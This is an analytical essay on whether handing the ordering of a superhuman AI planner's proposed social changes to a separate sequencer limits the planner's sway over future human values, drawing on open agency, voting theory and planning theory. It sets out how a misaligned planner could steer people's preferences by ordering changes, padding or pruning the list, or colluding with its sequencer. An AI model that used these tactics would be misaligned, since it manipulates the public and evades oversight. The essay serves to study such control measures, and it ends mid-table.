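# Giving the order of changes to a separate system: can it limit a superhuman planner's influence on future values?

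## The proposal to give the order of changes to a separate system

In artificial intelligence, a planner is a system that works out which steps to take towards a goal and, normally, in what order. Suppose a government asks a planner far more skilled than any person for a long series of changes to how people live, such as new kinds of school, new forms of work, and new laws on what machines may do. The planner designs each change, or stage of the plan, and describes its requirements and effects. People approve or reject each stage before they see the next.

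Requiring people's agreement to every change may not make this arrangement safe, because their views shift as they live with what they have agreed to. A town that has had driverless taxis for five years may vote for a ban on private cars that it would have rejected at the start. A planner that can predict such shifts could, without lying or forcing anything on anyone, choose an order in which people sincerely approve each change and arrive at the outcome it favours. The result might also be hard to undo, since early choices about values could have extremely persistent effects, as William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025).

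One remedy is to have the planner design the changes and a separate sequencer decide their order. The sequencer could be another AI system, a person, a rule or a lottery.

### Open agency, and a component with a similar name

Dividing a job like this among separate systems is part of a wider design called open agency. In *The Open Agency Model* (2023), Eric Drexler contrasts it with an older picture of advanced AI, in which a single agent has its own goals, forms plans that outsiders may be unable to read, and carries them out itself, so people face a powerful and possibly deceptive opponent. In an open agency, people supply the goals as prompts to several different generative models. The models propose plans, most of which are discarded. Critics, which are diverse and independent mechanisms for comparing and evaluating plans, help people select one. Other systems then implement it in small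 steps, on a schedule and within a budget, while monitors watch the results and guide revisions.

Drexler's proposal is meant for work such as building a factory or developing a drug, which already takes many skills coordinated over time. He thinks a single agent may do perfectly well at driving a car. He makes a fairly modest claim for the divided design. Methods for making AI systems do what people intend are imperfect, and he expects separate roles, small steps and readable plans to make those methods more effective and their failures less catastrophic. One early reader objected, in a comment under the post, that the whole could go wrong even if all the parts were mostly sound, for instance because each part is under pressure to win a larger budget.

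The design describes roles and the relations between them, but leaves open how capable the system in each role is. As Drexler writes, "division of labor does not imply division of competence." A critic can be as clever as the proposer whose plans it judges. By the same reasoning, a sequencer need not be a weak system, although people often imagine a check on a superhuman planner as something weaker than the planner.

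Drexler's scheme has no separate role for deciding the order of changes. The critics compare whole plans, which normally include an order. Someone who rejects one plan and accepts another with the same changes rearranged has chosen an order, but only from those the proposers submitted. Ten changes can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, and a committee that compares five plans sees at most five of them. Giving the order to a sequencer therefore means dividing the roles further, so that the proposer chooses the changes and the sequencer orders them.

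The closest thing to a sequencer in the open agency literature, at least by name, is the "agenda-setting system" in a design by David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad. In this design, people and AI systems would build a formal model of the world, list what they want and what they want to avoid, and train an AI policy inside the model with proofs that it respects the list. davidad's December 2022 draft, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, describes the agenda-setting system in one sentence, as helping human representatives agree on which principles and intended outcomes to negotiate. Kolly and Segerie, in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (2023), which davidad proofread, give the system a larger role. It recommends which physical phenomenon to add to the world model next and which moral requirement to formalize next. It also helps stakeholders choose among large courses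 of action, such as "nanobots everywhere" or a very persuasive chatbot. Kolly and Segerie do not mark it as one of the important components.

The agenda-setting system does a different job from ordering social changes. It orders work on a model before the AI acts on the world, so nobody has to live under the first moral requirement on the list before discussing the second, though spending a month formalising one principle could still affect how people see the next. Where the system deals with action, it helps people decide which course to take, but not what comes first within that course. The trained policy determines that order, because a policy is a rule for what to do next in each situation. Under davidad's design, a planner that leans towards certain values would therefore still control the order of changes, within whatever limits the proofs impose.

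In March 2024 davidad also added a note to the draft saying that it had largely been replaced by his thesis for Safeguarded AI, a programme of the British research agency ARIA. The programme has since moved further from the draft. In the second version of the thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann explains that the first version aimed at a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind verifiable "gatekeepers", and that timely international agreement on this has become less likely. The programme now builds tools with which AI agents can produce mathematically verified software and models. Ammann keeps some work on how groups with different preferences can agree on acceptable risks, but it concerns what a safety specification should contain. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page gives cybersecurity as the main field of application and lists davidad as a technical advisor. This work offers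 anyone building a sequencer a precedent for separating roles, but no component ready for use.

### Why the order matters: three changes

A small example shows what the planner gains from setting the order. People vote once on each of three changes, A, B and C. At the start they would accept A and B but reject C. Living with A makes them accept C and reject B. Living with B makes them reject both A and C. Living with C has no further effect.

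For example, let A be an AI tutor for every child, B much smaller school classes, and C the closure of schools. Parents might welcome tutors or smaller classes and be appalled at closure. If good tutors come first, after some years parents may see little point in paying for more teachers and little loss in closing the buildings. If small classes come first, they may after some years want neither the tutors nor the closures.

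The three changes can come in six orders:

| Order of offers | How people vote | What they end up with |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | accept A, reject B, accept C | A and C |
| A, C, B | accept A, accept C, reject B | A and C |
| B, A, C | accept B, reject A, reject C | B |
| B, C, A | accept B, reject C, reject A | B |
| C, A, B | reject C, accept A, reject B | A |
| C, B, A | reject C, accept B, reject A | B |

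People adopt C in two of the six, the ones that begin with A. Now take a planner that wants C, in the thin sense that it picks whatever makes C likelier. (Training could leave a system with such a leaning without anyone intending it.) If the planner sets the order, it puts A first and gets C for certain. If the order is random, it gets C one time in three. The difference, 2/3, is the planner's leverage. In general:

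leverage = P(preferred outcome, if the planner sets the order) − P(preferred outcome, if the order is random)

When people's responses are fully predictable, as they are here, leverage is 1 − *k*/*n*!, where *k* is the number of the *n*! possible orders of *n* changes that lead to the preferred outcome. This formula applies only if at least one order leads there; otherwise, leverage is zero.

The same three changes give different leverage to planners with different aims. A planner that wants B can get it for certain and would get it half the time by chance, so its leverage is 1/2. A planner that wants A without C can get it from only one of the six orders, C then A then B, so its leverage is 5/6. Control of the order helps a planner most when people would rarely reach its preferred outcome by chance, and a superhuman planner should be good at finding the rare order that leads there.

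Votes do not reveal this, because every vote in the table is sincere. Asking people afterwards does not reveal it either, because people who ended up with tutors and no schools and people who ended up with small classes do not want what the other group got, so both groups may well report that things turned out fine.

Part of the effect of order comes from the rule that each change gets only one vote. If people could vote again on C after the first round, the order C, A, B would also end in closure. This would raise the planner's chance under a random order to one half and lower its leverage to one half. Order would still matter, because whichever of A and B comes first would shut out the other.

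Economists have studied sequences of this kind outside the context of AI. In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, von Weizsäcker (2013) studies "improvement sequences", in which people prefer each step when they take it, but their preferences change along the way. He proves that if preferences are adaptive (roughly, people come to favour what they already have) and meet conditions such as continuity, no improvement sequence can run in a circle. Positions can therefore be ranked on a fixed scale where later ones in a sequence are always higher than earlier ones, which he needs to defend welfare economics when tastes change. The school example has no circle either, but it still has three different end points because its changes are all-or-nothing and get one vote each, unlike the smooth choices in his theorem. So proving that nobody can lead people round in a circle would not show that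 leverage is zero.

### What leverage leaves out

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines a related measure of how far a system shifts what people want. The measure compares how preferences develop under the system's policy with how they would develop under a baseline policy, using a standard distance between probability distributions. The paper also proposes limits on the size and speed of the shift. The right baseline depends on the cultural and developmental context, and in some cases it may be minimal intervention.

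Leverage is also measured against what would otherwise have happened, but its baseline is much narrower, namely the same changes in random order. This isolates the effect of order, which the split is supposed to remove, but it does not count the influence the planner has through designing the changes. If the planner designs them so that every order ends in C, its leverage is zero, even though its influence on what people later value may be enormous.

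The planner can also influence the outcome more subtly, through what it puts on the list. Suppose it submits two tutoring schemes instead of one, and either affects people just as A did. People adopt C whenever a tutoring scheme comes first, which happens two times in four under a random order. The planner's chance of getting C by luck rises from one third to one half, so its leverage falls from 2/3 to 1/2 because it has less to gain from setting the order. Low leverage is therefore reassuring only if somebody else has checked what is on the list. The baseline in *Constructive Alignment* would in principle detect this second kind of influence, but it would require estimating how people's preferences would have developed under a different policy.

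### Who or what could set the order

At least six versions of the split seem worth telling apart, and they fail in different ways.

- A weaker AI system could be the sequencer, one that its developers understand and trust better than they do the planner. It may have no leaning towards C at all. But to see the danger in starting with tutors, it would have to foresee what tutors do to people's opinion of schools, and that is the kind of forecast at which the planner is better.
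- An equally capable system with independent training could make that forecast. Drexler's point about competence leaves room for this. The difficulty is that the power to set the order has changed hands without getting any smaller: a sequencer with a leaning towards small classes can put B first and get B every time.
- A person or a committee could do it. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later restatement of Drexler's ideas, gives the choice among plans to people, with AI systems to point out problems and clarify trade-offs. People have a standing to decide such things that no AI system has. They also probably have less foresight than the weaker AI system above, so a lot depends on where their advice comes from.
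- A fixed rule could do it, such as cheapest first or easiest to reverse first. Nobody can talk a rule round. However, a planner that knows the rule can design changes to suit it, and a tutoring scheme priced a little below smaller classes will go first. (In the example, plain alphabetical order would already hand the planner C.)
- A lottery brings leverage to zero by definition and leaves C with its one chance in three. There is a precedent of sorts in davidad's draft, where the component that settles bargains between stakeholders takes its random numbers from a public source that anyone can verify. A lottery is also blind to good reasons for an order, for example that it is wise to try the reversible change before the irreversible one.
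- Several planners could compete, each with its own list of changes and its own order. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* has multiple systems propose alternatives and sharpen their criticism of one another. A rival that favours small classes has every incentive to point out that tutors first means no small classes later. If all the planners favour closure, none of them has.

A committee could also combine these versions by ruling out the orders it thinks are reckless and drawing lots among the rest. This may be more sensible than any single version.

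### Three doubts

No published experiment seems to have measured a planner's leverage over the same set of changes with and without a separate sequencer. The case for separating the two has to rest on evidence from neighbouring fields, which would need to resolve three doubts.

It is unclear whether the order of changes can be separated from their content. The planner describes what each change requires, so if it lists tutors as a prerequisite for both of the other changes, a sequencer that respects prerequisites has to start with tutors. The doubt remains even if every listed prerequisite is real, because the design of a change can depend on what came before it. A school reform for families who have lived with tutors for five years differs from one for families who have never seen a tutor, even if both are labeled B. So if the planner does not choose the order, either it redesigns each change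 when its turn comes, which gives it a new chance to influence the outcome each time, or people vote on designs made for circumstances that no longer hold.

It is also doubtful that a weaker sequencer would stay independent of the planner, since it works largely from the planner's descriptions. Drexler counts readable plans as an advantage of open agency, and remarks that a poorly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection. This helps against obscure plans, but much less against descriptions that are clear, accurate and selective. For example, the planner could correctly describe tutors as cheap and popular but leave out their effect on later votes. How much gets past the sequencer presumably depends on the capability gap, meaning the difference in skill between the planner and the system checking it. If the planner's descriptions lead the sequencer to put A first eight times in ten,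 the planner gets C with probability 0.8, compared with 1/3 by chance and 1 with full control. It has then recovered 70% of its leverage, measured as the gap between chance and full control.

The remaining doubt is whether two AI systems in these roles would act independently. They might collude, meaning that they work together toward a goal their deployers did not set. They might also share errors without coordinating. For example, two models trained on much the same text could both regard tutors as the natural place to start. Drexler expects adversarial roles and diverse training to make collusion unlikely. davidad finds his arguments convincing but adds that success takes careful design and large ensembles of systems, and that in an unconstrained two-player game the probability of collusion probably approaches 1 as the players become more superintelligent. One planner facing one sequencer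 looks like a two-player game. If davidad is right, this simplest AI version of the split is the most exposed to collusion, and several competing planners or a panel of sequencers would be a better place to start. A lottery cannot collude with the planner, but the planner still decides what goes into the draw.

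## Voting theory on who controls the order of proposals

Voting theorists usually picture a committee that chooses one policy by majority vote, comparing two options at a time. An agenda setter, such as the committee's chair, decides which proposals come to a vote and when. A proposal passes only if a majority prefers it to the default, which is the option that stands if the proposal fails. The setter therefore cannot impose a policy, but theorists have found conditions under which the majority requirement protects voters very little.

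Majority preferences can be inconsistent even when every voter's preferences are consistent. Sometimes one option, the Condorcet winner, beats each of the others in a head-to-head majority vote. If people vote for what they prefer and each new proposal faces the winner of the last vote, the Condorcet winner prevails in any order. But there may be no Condorcet winner, because one majority may prefer x to y, another y to z, and a third z to x. Whoever picks the order can then use this cycle to influence which option wins.

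### Four policies and three voters

The most pessimistic result comes from Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*. Their working paper, *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022), contains a small example that also helps to explain what earlier theorists found. A committee chooses among four policies, w, x, y and z. The setter has no vote. She likes w best, then x, then y, then z, and the default at the start is z. There are three voters, whom we can call Ana, Ben and Cleo:

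| Voter | Ranking, from best to worst |
|---|---|
| Ana | z, w, x, y |
| Ben | x, y, z, w |
| Cleo | y, z, w, x |

By two votes to one, w beats x, x beats y, y beats z, y beats w, and z beats x. The setter wants to move the committee from z to w, the only policy that all three voters like less than z.

McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, pointed out that a setter can do this if voters are short-sighted, meaning they treat each vote as if it were the last. The setter proposes y, then x, then w. Ben and Cleo vote for y over z, Ana and Ben vote for x over y, and Ana and Cleo vote for w over x. The committee never votes on w against z.

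This can happen without specially chosen rankings. McKelvey's *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979) shows that when policies vary along several dimensions, a chain of majority votes generally connects almost any two of them. Its assumptions are fairly weak, and the main one is that no two people's preferences coincide locally. A setter can then usually design an agenda that ends at almost any policy, including policies that are worse for everyone than some alternative.

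Foresight gives voters some protection. In *Uncovered Sets and Sophisticated Voting Outcomes with Implications for Agenda Institutions* (conference paper 1981, journal article 1984), Shepsle and Weingast assume that voters know the whole list of coming proposals and vote with the final outcome in mind. The setter has to fix that list in advance, and she can then reach only policies that the default does not "cover". Policy A covers policy B if a majority prefers A to B and every policy that beats A also beats B. In the example, z covers w, because z beats w and y, the only policy that beats z, also beats w. But z does not cover x, because y beats z and loses to x.

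The setter can therefore get x but not w. She announces that she will propose x first and y second. Everyone knows that if x fails, y will beat z in the final vote, so the vote on x is in effect a choice between x and y. Ana prefers z to x, but y is her worst outcome, so she joins Ben in voting for x.

This protection depends on the form of the agenda. Ordeshook and Schwartz (1987), in *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, objected that theorists had considered only amendment agendas, in which each proposal faces the survivor of earlier votes, while actual committees often use other forms. When they allowed every form common in parliaments, the setter had more influence, even over strategic voters. In the example of the four policies, suppose the committee stops as soon as it accepts a proposal, and the setter commits to offering w, then x, then y. If the committee gets as far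 as y, y will pass. Foresighted voters therefore treat the vote on x as a choice between x and y, which x wins, and the vote on w as a choice between w and x, which w wins. The setter gets her favourite, w, with a list she fixed in advance.

### A setter who adapts to each vote

Ali and colleagues drop the fixed list. Their setter chooses each proposal after seeing the last vote. She cannot commit to later proposals in advance, so she can no longer make threats that she would not want to carry out. But in the example she gets w, even though the voters foresee everything.

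To see why, start from the last round. The setter proposes whichever policy she likes best among those that a majority prefers to the default. If the default is z, this is y. If it is y, she proposes x, and if it is x, she proposes w. Now go back one round and suppose that the default is still z. If the committee accepts y, the last round will turn y into x. If it rejects y, the last round will turn z into y anyway. A majority prefers x to y, so it accepts y in order to get x. The same reasoning fills in the rest of this table of final outcomes:

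| Current default | One round left | Two rounds left | Three rounds left |
|---|---|---|---|
| z | y | x | w |
| y | x | w | w |
| x | w | w | w |
| w | w | w | w |

With three rounds left and a default of z, the setter proposes y. Accepting y leads to w, and rejecting it leads to x. Ana and Cleo prefer w to x, so they vote for y, although it is Ana's least favourite policy. Ben prefers y to z but votes against y because he sees that it leads to w. Ana and Cleo then pass x and w for the same reason they passed y. Both would rather have kept z, but no vote gives them that choice, because if they reject y, the setter can lead the committee to x. The same proposals, y, x and then w, also worked on short-sighted voters, so an observer who saw only the proposals and which of them passed could not tell which kind of voter sat on the committee. The individual ballots would show the difference, since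 a short-sighted Ben votes for y.

The result holds whenever the problem is what Ali and colleagues call manipulable, meaning that for every policy other than the setter's favourite, she and a majority both strictly prefer some other policy. If there are finitely many policies and nobody is indifferent between any two, she gets her favourite from any starting default, as long as the number of rounds is at least the number of policies minus one. If the problem is not manipulable, there are defaults from which she never gets her favourite. For example, if a majority preferred x to w, she could not move the committee off x.

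How often the condition holds depends on the kind of choice. Ali and colleagues consider policies as points in a space, where each person prefers points closer to an ideal of their own:

- With one dimension, such as a left–right scale, the condition generally fails. The setter cannot improve on any policy that lies between her own ideal and the median voter's.
- With two dimensions, it fails whenever her ideal lies outside the area that the voters' ideals span.
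- With three or more, it holds for almost every arrangement of ideals, even when the voters nearly agree with one another and the setter wants something very different.

An agenda setter who faces a one- or two-dimensional choice therefore gains from bundling it with other issues, including ones where she already has what she wants.

Side payments also make a problem manipulable, because the setter can take from one voter and give part of the proceeds to the others. Requiring more than a simple majority only slows her down. If the rule requires *q* votes out of *n*, with *q* smaller than *n*, she needs at most *n*/(*n* − *q*) rounds, rounded up. That is at most three rounds for any rule up to two thirds, and at most ten for a rule that requires 90 votes out of 101. If Ana, Ben and Cleo each had a veto, no series of proposals could replace z, but a bad default that most people wanted to leave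 would also stay in place.

For a planner that designs social changes, this is worrying but not conclusive. A change to schooling also affects taxes, family life and work, and a planner that writes the proposals can bundle issues however it likes. But a short list of all-or-nothing changes looks more like the four-policy example than like a continuous space. With finitely many options, the condition holds for only some sets of preferences.

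### Why a deadline helps the setter

In the example, the voters know which round is the last. Ali and colleagues compare this with earlier models by Diermeier and Fong and by Anesi and Seidmann, in which voting has no fixed end. In one version, voting stops only when the setter proposes no further change or loses a vote. Starting from z, she can then get no further than y. Once y is the default, she would like to propose x, but the voters refuse it because they know she would go on from x to w, and a majority prefers y to w.

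A last round removes this fear. When the setter proposes x in the last round, everyone knows that she cannot amend it later, so a majority can safely accept it. The prospect of that acceptance wins her the earlier votes. In all problems with finitely many policies and strict preferences, the setter does at least as well with many rounds as with one, and at least as well with one as with no limit. She may therefore want to create a deadline, for example by declaring a crisis or by attaching her proposal to a matter with a real deadline, such as a debt ceiling.

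Having no deadline protects only voters who look ahead, because short-sighted voters would accept y, x and w in turn however many rounds there were.

### Taking the order away from the setter

In these models, the setter controls both what the committee votes on and when. Separating the two means that the planner submits a list and something else orders it. Suppose that the list is w, x and y, that the default is z, and that the committee votes on each policy once, against whatever has survived so far. The table gives the final outcome for each order, first with short-sighted voters and then with voters who know the order in advance and look ahead:

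| Order of offers | Short-sighted voters | Foresighted voters |
|---|---|---|
| w, x, y | y | x |
| w, y, x | x | z |
| x, w, y | y | x |
| x, y, w | y | y |
| y, w, x | x | z |
| y, x, w | w | y |

Short-sighted voters end up with w in one of the six possible orders, x in two and y in three. A planner whose goal is w can guarantee it by setting the order, while a random order produces w with probability 1/6. The planner's leverage is the difference, 5/6. Leverage is 2/3 for a planner whose goal is x and 1/2 for one whose goal is y.

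Foresighted voters who know the order in advance never end up with w. Two orders lead them to x, two to y and two to z. So if the planner had to announce its order before the first vote and stick to it, it could not get w, even though it wrote the order. Banks (1985), in *Sophisticated voting outcomes and agenda control*, worked out in general which policies foresighted voters can end up with under this procedure.

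The planner could get w by choosing the order as it goes along. It offers w first. If w passes, it offers y next and x last. If y passed, x would then replace it, but a majority prefers w to x, so voters reject both y and x, and w stands. If w fails, the planner offers x and then y, and the outcome is x. The first vote is therefore a choice between w and x, and w wins. The planner is certain to get w this way, but an order drawn at random and announced beforehand never produces w, so the planner's leverage is 1.

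The same calculation applies to a sequencer with its own preferences, because the trick requires only the ability to choose the next proposal after each vote. For foresighted voters, it therefore matters a great deal whether someone fixes the order before voting starts, and this may matter more than who fixes it.

In the example, majorities prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x, so majority rule cannot rank the options and the committee as a whole has no favorite. Drawing the order at random therefore picks the winner by chance.

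### Random proposers, content and precedence

Theorists have also looked for procedures whose outcomes depend less on chance. In *Voting with Random Proposers* (2024, revised August 2026), Gersbach and Valkanova study a procedure that draws a new proposer from the population in every round. The proposer can suggest any policy on a scale from 0 to 1, and everyone votes between it and the previous winner. Only the winner of the last round takes effect. In the model, each person's dislike of a policy is proportional to its squared distance from their ideal, and everyone knows how the ideals are distributed.

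In this setting, the median ideal is the Condorcet winner, and most proposers before the last round do best by proposing it, even if they want something else. Suppose ideals are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the first of two proposers has an ideal of 0. If she proposes 0 and it becomes the default, the next proposer can win by proposing their own ideal, wherever it falls on the scale, so her expected loss is 1/3. If she proposes the median, 0.5, nothing can displace it and her loss is 1/4.

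When ideals are distributed fairly symmetrically, the committee reaches the Condorcet winner in two rounds. In more lopsided cases, people at the far end of the longer tail may risk proposing their own ideal, but this works only if every later proposer before the last round also comes from that tail. Under Gersbach and Valkanova's conditions on the shape of the distribution, six rounds are enough to reach the Condorcet winner with probability above 96.8%. Whether voters look ahead makes no difference.

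This result is attractive, but it depends on the choices lying along a single dimension, where an adaptive setter is already much weaker. Gersbach and Valkanova leave cases where majority preferences cycle to future research. Their procedure also lets a random citizen choose both the content and the order of proposals. If a community instead draws at random from several AI planners, it gets the same moderation only if the planners' leanings are spread around those of its median member.

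Gersbach's *Propose or Vote* (2025) studies a rule under which anyone who makes a proposal gives up their vote. With an odd number of people whose ideals lie on a single scale, there is an equilibrium in which only the median person proposes, since anyone else would lose a vote and gain nothing. With an even number, there can be worse equilibria. If four people have ideals at −4, −3, 3 and 4, the two at the extremes may both propose their own ideals, and a coin then decides between them. Losing a vote would do little to deter an AI planner, which has no vote to give up.

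Another approach is to let the content of the options determine their order. Kleiner and Moldovanu (2017), in *Content-Based Agendas and Qualified Majorities in Sequential Voting*, study voters who know their own preferences but not one another's. These preferences are single-peaked, meaning each voter likes options less the further they lie from a favourite. If the agenda runs "from the extremes to the middle", honest voting is an equilibrium that no voter would regret even after learning what everyone else wanted. Voters then don't need strategic skill or good guesses about others, which should appeal to anyone worried about a planner that outguesses them. Moldovanu and Kleiner, in *Abortions, Brexit, and Trees*, consider options that fit on a branching tree but not on a left–right line. Each vote splits the remaining tree into two connected parts.

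Many legislatures already have rules of this kind. Horan (2021), in *Agendas in legislative decision-making*, relates the formal models to two of them, a rule of precedence in Anglo-American bodies and a rule that orders proposals by extremeness in bodies with a Euro-Latin tradition. Bredereck, Chen and colleagues (2015) note in *Parliamentary Voting Procedures* that the order can also depend on the speaker, the government or when members submitted their proposals.

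An impersonal rule can still work badly. Bredereck and colleagues give an example in which three voters rank the options a, b, c; b, a, c; and c, a, b. Option a is the Condorcet winner, meaning that it beats each of the others head to head. Many European parliaments use the successive procedure, in which voters take the options in turn and accept one only if a majority prefers it to everything still to come. If a comes first, it fails because only one voter in three prefers it to both b and c, and b then beats c. When voters are honest, the procedure guarantees that a Condorcet winner is chosen only if it comes last or second to last.

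A planner can also exploit an ordering rule it knows. If proposals come up in order of submission, a planner can lead short-sighted voters to w by submitting y, then x, then w. If the most extreme proposal comes first, a planner that describes its own proposals has a large say in which one counts as most extreme.

### What the list alone still gives

*Strategic Candidacy and Voting Procedures* (Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton, 2001) covers voting procedures in which no single voter dictates the result and a unanimous favourite always wins. It proves that under every such procedure, in some situations, a candidate who cannot win can change who does by entering or withdrawing.

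The four-policy example illustrates how a planner could use control over the list. Suppose the voters are short-sighted and a lottery sets the order. If the planner leaves x off the list, y wins in either order of the remaining two. If it leaves off y, z stays in place, again in either order. A planner that wants y or z can therefore get it without controlling the order.

A planner that wants w is worse off, because no way of shortening the list raises its chance above the original 1/6. It can do better by lengthening the list. If it submits *k* near-identical versions of w along with x and y, the chance of ending with some version of w under a random order is 1/2 − 1/(*k* + 2). With one version this is 1/6, and with ten it is 5/12. Random order alone therefore keeps this planner's chance below 1/2, and a sequencer that merges near-duplicates before the draw would return it to 1/6.

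Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton (2002), in *Voting by successive elimination and strategic candidacy*, find that when candidates can decide whether to stand, the set of possible winners grows only slightly under procedures like this one. That is mildly reassuring about candidates, but each of them controls only one entry, and a planner that writes the whole list has much more influence over the outcome.

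### When the stages change what people want

These theorists all assume that people want the same things in the last round as in the first. They also mostly assume that only the final policy matters, whereas people would live with each stage of a social plan for years. Only some of their results seem likely to hold for such plans.

The basic warning about order still holds when preferences can change, and it probably becomes more serious. With fixed preferences, whoever sets the order can influence the outcome only if voters disagree in particular ways. In the example of the tutors and the schools, everyone could have identical views at every point, and the order would still decide whether the schools close. So the setter can have influence where voting theory would predict little. Bredereck and colleagues found that successful agenda control was very rare in real voting data, but this is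 only limited reassurance. Their experiments took the voters' preferences as given, so they could not have detected an order that works by changing those preferences.

Finding the right order becomes much harder, though it takes no special talent when preferences are fixed and known. Bredereck and colleagues give a method for the amendment procedure whose running time grows in proportion to *nm*² + *m*³ for *n* voters and *m* options, or roughly a hundred thousand steps for a thousand voters and ten options. In *Agenda-manipulation in ranking* (2020), Curello and Sinander study a committee that ranks options by voting on pairs, and show that a chair who knows nothing about the voters' preferences can do as well as one who knows them perfectly. She can use a simple sorting method, choosing each pair based on the votes so far. They add that the committee could equally be a single leader with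 inconsistent judgements and the chair his "crafty advisor".

Curello and Sinander's proof requires that a vote between two options come out the same whatever has happened before. That condition fails if living with tutors changes people's view of schools. The chair then can't infer from a vote how the same vote would go later, and an ignorant chair has no guarantee of doing well. In the worst case, the chair has to forecast how people will respond to every possible order of the changes. An ordinary chair would find manipulating the order this way difficult, but a superhuman planner might not. A weaker sequencer that could easily spot a rigged order when preferences are fixed might miss one that works by changing them.

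It is less clear how well foresight protects voters whose preferences will change. A parent who realises that tutors will eventually make her welcome the closure of schools can vote against tutors now. If she judges outcomes by her present values, foresight could protect her completely. But she may think that her later self deserves a say because she will know more about life with tutors, and theories that assume fixed preferences don't address this. She also has to predict her own future opinions, which is harder than predicting how a known majority will vote.

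The case for random proposers weakens if living under a policy changes people's ideals. Suppose that the default is 0.3, the median ideal is 0.5, and the first proposer gets the committee to accept 0.7. If ideals don't change, a later proposer can move the policy anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7. If people live with 0.7 long enough for the median ideal to move to 0.65, a later proposer can reach only the range from 0.6 to 0.7. Later proposers can then undo less of the first proposer's change, so she has less reason to moderate it. The procedure may still find the Condorcet winner, but the first proposer will have helped determine which policy that is.

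Orders based on content have a similar problem. Closing schools may be the most extreme option today but a moderate one after five years of tutors, so an order that initially ran from the extremes to the middle may no longer do so by the later stages. Someone could redo the order after each stage, but Kleiner and Moldovanu's result does not cover voters whose choice today changes what they will want tomorrow, so honest voting might no longer be in their interest.

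Social change usually has no last round, which ought to help voters who look ahead. But some changes are very hard to reverse. Once a town has sold its school buildings, people know the question is more or less settled, and this could help a planner as a deadline helps the setter. A sequencer that puts the stages that are hardest to reverse late might therefore do some good even if it cannot forecast how opinions will change.

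A random order still leaves the planner in control of which proposals are listed. In the school example, leaving smaller classes off the list raises the chance of closure to one half, just as adding a second tutoring scheme did. If the planner does both, listing closure and nine tutoring schemes but no smaller classes, closure wins unless the lottery puts it first, so the planner gets its way nine times in ten without any say over the order.

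## Planning theory on separating the order of steps from the steps

A planner that states what each change requires can still influence the order after a separate sequencer takes over. Planning theory is the branch of computer science that studies how to find steps that lead to a goal. Its researchers have long worked out how much of a finished plan's order the steps need.

Their usual tool is the partial-order plan, which fixes only the orderings its steps need. A partial-order plan for breakfast requires the water to boil before you pour the tea and the bread to toast before you butter it, but leaves open whether you start with the tea or the toast. *Computational Aspects of Reordering Plans* (Bäckström 2011, first published in 1998) gives the standard definitions. Under them, a partial-order plan is valid only if every full order it permits would reach the goal.

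### Why one step must come before another

Planning theorists recognise three reasons for an ordering:

- The earlier step supplies something that the later one needs. If pupils are to learn from AI tutors after their school closes, the tutors have to be in place first.
- The later step would destroy something that the earlier one uses. A summer course in the school hall has to come before the sale of the building.
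- The earlier step destroys something that the later one must restore. If builders are going to cut through a school's internet cable, they should do so before the engineers connect the tutors.

Sometimes the steps can go in more than one order. If one step supplies something that a second step uses, and a third step destroys it, the third can go before the first or after the second, but not between them. Either position may work, but writing the plan as a sequence requires picking one.

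A sequencer can undo more of a planner's choices if it can reorder the plan than if it can only deorder it. Deordering means removing ordering constraints without adding any, while reordering means changing them in any way that leaves the plan valid. In Bäckström's example, a toy-car factory has a nine-step plan that mounts the wheels on the chassis and then the top. The plan takes 29 units of time when done one step at a time. Some of its constraints are unnecessary, since the wheels can travel to the workstation while an air tank fills, and removing all such constraints cuts the time to 25. The chassis can be at only one workstation at a time, so one part has to be mounted first, and deordering cannot change which one the planner chose. Reordering can put the top on first, which saves much more time.

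A sequencer that only removes unnecessary orderings from the planner's sequence therefore keeps the planner's choice wherever two stages could go in either order but not at the same time. In a plan for social change, one would expect to find leverage in those choices. Bäckström also analyses a published algorithm that turns sequences into partial-order plans, and shows that it can give different results for the same three steps depending on the sequence it starts from. It would be safer for the planner to hand over an unordered list of stages, with what each one needs, supplies and destroys.

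### How hard it is to find the freest order

A program can remove needless orderings by trying each in turn, removing it if the plan still works without it, and stopping when it can remove no more. This is fast if the program can quickly check whether a plan works. But removing a different ordering first might have left fewer. Finding the fewest possible is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Bäckström shows that, under a standard assumption, no fast method can guarantee even getting within a constant factor of the fewest.

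His proof traces the difficulty to choosing which earlier steps must come before a later one. Suppose a final step needs twenty conditions, and a dozen earlier steps each supply a few of them. To leave as many steps as possible free of a fixed order, you have to find the smallest group of steps that together supply all twenty, because only that group has to come before the final step. Finding that group is a well-known hard problem. The proof also shows that a step needs a condition, which there may be several ways to supply. A planner that lists "tutors" as a prerequisite for closing schools has named one means of meeting the actual condition, which is that pupils have some way to learn.

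None of this rules out a weak sequencer. A computer can try every order of ten stages. Complexity theory is also mildly encouraging. Bäckström notes that planning is PSPACE-complete or worse, while improving the order of a finished plan is at most NP-complete, which most computer scientists believe is easier. A system that could not have designed the stages might still order them well, provided it has an accurate description of them and can quickly check whether an order works.

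That second condition is a problem for plans that change people's minds. The quick checks that Bäckström cites are for planning languages in which a step has the same effects whenever it happens. But the effect of offering to close the schools depends on what people have already experienced. Planning researchers call this a conditional effect, and Noor and Siddiqui (2026), in *Improving Plan Execution Flexibility using Block-Substitution*, exclude problems with such effects from their experiments. Methods for conditional effects exist, but somebody still has to write down the effects, which here means forecasting how opinions will change.

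### How much freedom the steps allow

Researchers measure how freely a plan's steps can be ordered by its flex, the share of all pairs of steps that the plan leaves unordered. A strict sequence has a flex of 0, and a plan whose steps can go in any order has a flex of 1. *Execution Flexibility in Automated Planning* (Islam, Noor and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of raising flex on 3,345 plans from 46 domains of the International Planning Competitions, which set standard problems involving, for example, lifts, robots and lorries.

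| Method | What it may change | Mean flex | Plans solved | Mean time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping needless orderings | Removes orderings | 0.247 | all | 1.1 |
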